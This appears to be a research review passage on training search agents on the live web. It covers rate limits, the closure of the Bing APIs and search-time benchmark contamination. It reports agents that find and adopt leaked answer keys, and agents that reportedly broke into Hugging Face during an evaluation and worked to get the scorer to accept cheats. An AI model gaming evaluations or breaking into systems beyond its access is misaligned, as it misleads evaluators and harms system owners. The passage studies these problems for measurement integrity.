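In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent of the same name on the open web and ran into practical problems that a stored collection avoids. Each training step used 256 questions with 16 attempts each, or 4,096 attempts, and each attempt could make up to 10 calls to search or read pages. A provider that accepts 200 requests per second would need at least 20 seconds to serve one search from every attempt. At the prices implied by the SearchGym and ZeroSearch estimates, those 4,096 searches would cost about $3 to $37.

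The researchers spread the work over 50 servers and retried failed requests. They also stored search results for a set period, such as seven days, and reused them for identical queries to avoid new fees. Some websites blocked the crawler and returned irrelevant text or nothing. Such failures can lower the reward for a good query, because the reward depends only on the format and the F1 score of the final answer.

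Day-to-day changes may be less harmful than these failures because DeepResearcher trains with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same question made at about the same time. If an engine gets worse overnight, all 16 attempts suffer, and much of the effect cancels out, but a blocked page affects only some of them. Stored results could also create differences within a group, since one attempt might get week-old results while another, with slightly different wording, gets fresh ones. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure any of these effects.

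The experiment also excluded questions whose answers change, such as who currently runs Apple. This keeps the reference answers from going out of date, but it removes the questions for which live search is most useful. The experiment therefore tests training with noisy web pages more than training with changing facts.

Zheng and colleagues call training on the live web a fundamental requirement for robust research agents. Their best evidence comes from Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions. DeepResearcher answered 72.8% of them correctly, nine questions more than R1-Searcher (65.6%), which was trained with a local collection but searched the web in this test. However, R1-Searcher restricted every search to English Wikipedia, and Zheng and colleagues note that Bamboogle's questions require information from elsewhere. Its lower score may therefore reflect the pages it could reach rather than how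 it was trained.

Qu and colleagues take the opposite view, that training should copy the web's structure but leave out its random variation. Their agent did well on the live web after training on stored pages, and ZeroSearch's agents did about as well as agents trained on Google. Live training is evidently possible, but these results don't support the claim that it is necessary.

### When an engine closes its interface

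A trained policy also depends on continued access to its engine. Microsoft closed the Bing Search APIs, which let programs send queries and receive results, on August 11, 2025, after giving developers three months' notice. PPC Land (2025) estimated that the alternative would cost 40% to 483% more. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) cites reports that larger customers such as DuckDuckGo would be unaffected.

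Microsoft directed developers to Grounding with Bing Search. In this service, a language model hosted by Microsoft writes the queries, reads the results and returns an answer with citations (Microsoft's *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools*).

 

Developers don't see the raw results, according to Microsoft, although the response includes a link to the Bing query that the model used.

This makes a retrieval reward hard to compute, because recall and nDCG need the list of documents a query returns. A developer could check whether the right page is among the citations, but the citations also depend on which results the hosted model used. An outcome reward would still work, but a separately trained rewriter seems able to influence the search only through the text it gives the hosted model, and that model may change the tuned wording before it reaches Bing.

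Ma and colleagues trained their rewriter on Bing, so it would now need another route to that engine or a different engine. In Cha and colleagues' experiments, most rewriters did worse than the original question after a switch to a different engine. The closure of the original route to Bing shows that a tuned policy can lose access to its engine even if the ranking stays the same. But there appears to be no published comparison of a rewriter's performance before and after the closure, so the size of the loss in practice is unknown.

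### Finding the test's answers online

The live web also contains copies of the tests that researchers use to evaluate search agents. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often three Perplexity search agents retrieved such copies from Hugging Face. The rate was about 3.4% for all three on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, and about 1% on SimpleQA.

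Agents might score higher on the affected questions only because those questions are easier. To check, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leaks added about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. Even with Hugging Face blocked, papers, blogs and other copies may contain the same answers.

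Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguished three kinds of pages that agents retrieved: those on sites that host test material, those with the question's wording or source, and those with both the question and its answer. When tested on medical questions, Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, retrieved the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions, but for only about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA.

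According to the paper, contamination can raise scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the questions with no sign of test material. But the researchers found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could account for about 2 points at most. The rest of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty or leaks that they missed.

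A high rate of leaks need not mean a large gain, as their test of commercial agents on 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam collection, shows:

| Agent's developer | Questions whose answer was on a visited page | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valyu | 0% | – | 87% |
| Step | 9% | 92% | 93% |
| Gemini (Google) | 60% | 97% | 99% |

Gemini's agent visited pages containing the answer for 60 questions, but search raised its score by only 2 points because the agent could already answer nearly all of them without it. Valyu's agent seems to search restricted sources such as PubMed. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leak rate was 78%.

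Anthropic found similar problems with BrowseComp. Corrections to its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 list three more "unintended solutions" by a single agent and 11 by a group of agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the group still solved eight. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found nine more cases with a single agent and 11 with a group, and the group solved five of those 11 again in the rerun. The corrections lowered the two models' single-agent and group scores by 0.24 to 0.71 points.

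The queries are the best evidence of whether the models found the answers by accident or went looking for them, which these counts don't show. A query that names the test or asks for its answer key is a deliberate search, but one that repeats the question may bring up a leaked copy by accident. Wang and colleagues treat results from sites that host test material as a sign that the agent was looking for that material, though an ordinary medical query can also bring up an exam website.

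An agent that finds an answer by accident can still copy it deliberately. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, an agent found the official answer on Hugging Face, compared it with its own wrong answer and adopted the official one. It therefore received credit for a problem it hadn't solved.

METR, an AI evaluation group, and Redwood Research investigated much more deliberate behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for the evaluation within four hours, then worked for days to get the scorer to accept cheats. Their apparent motive, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, was to understand how the scorer worked.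 The investigation is not evidence about query rewriting, because it concerned agents attacking computer systems and didn't test what models learn from a retrieval reward.

Leaked answers could affect a query rewriter more directly if it trains on the live web. Retrieving a page that contains both a training question and its answer would earn the rewriter an answer-string reward, and the query most likely to find that page is the question copied word for word. Training could then favour copying because it finds leaked answers, even where a rewrite would find better sources. Zheng and colleagues removed questions that their model could answer from memory, but this filter doesn't detect answers posted online. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often retrieving such pages earns rewards during training.
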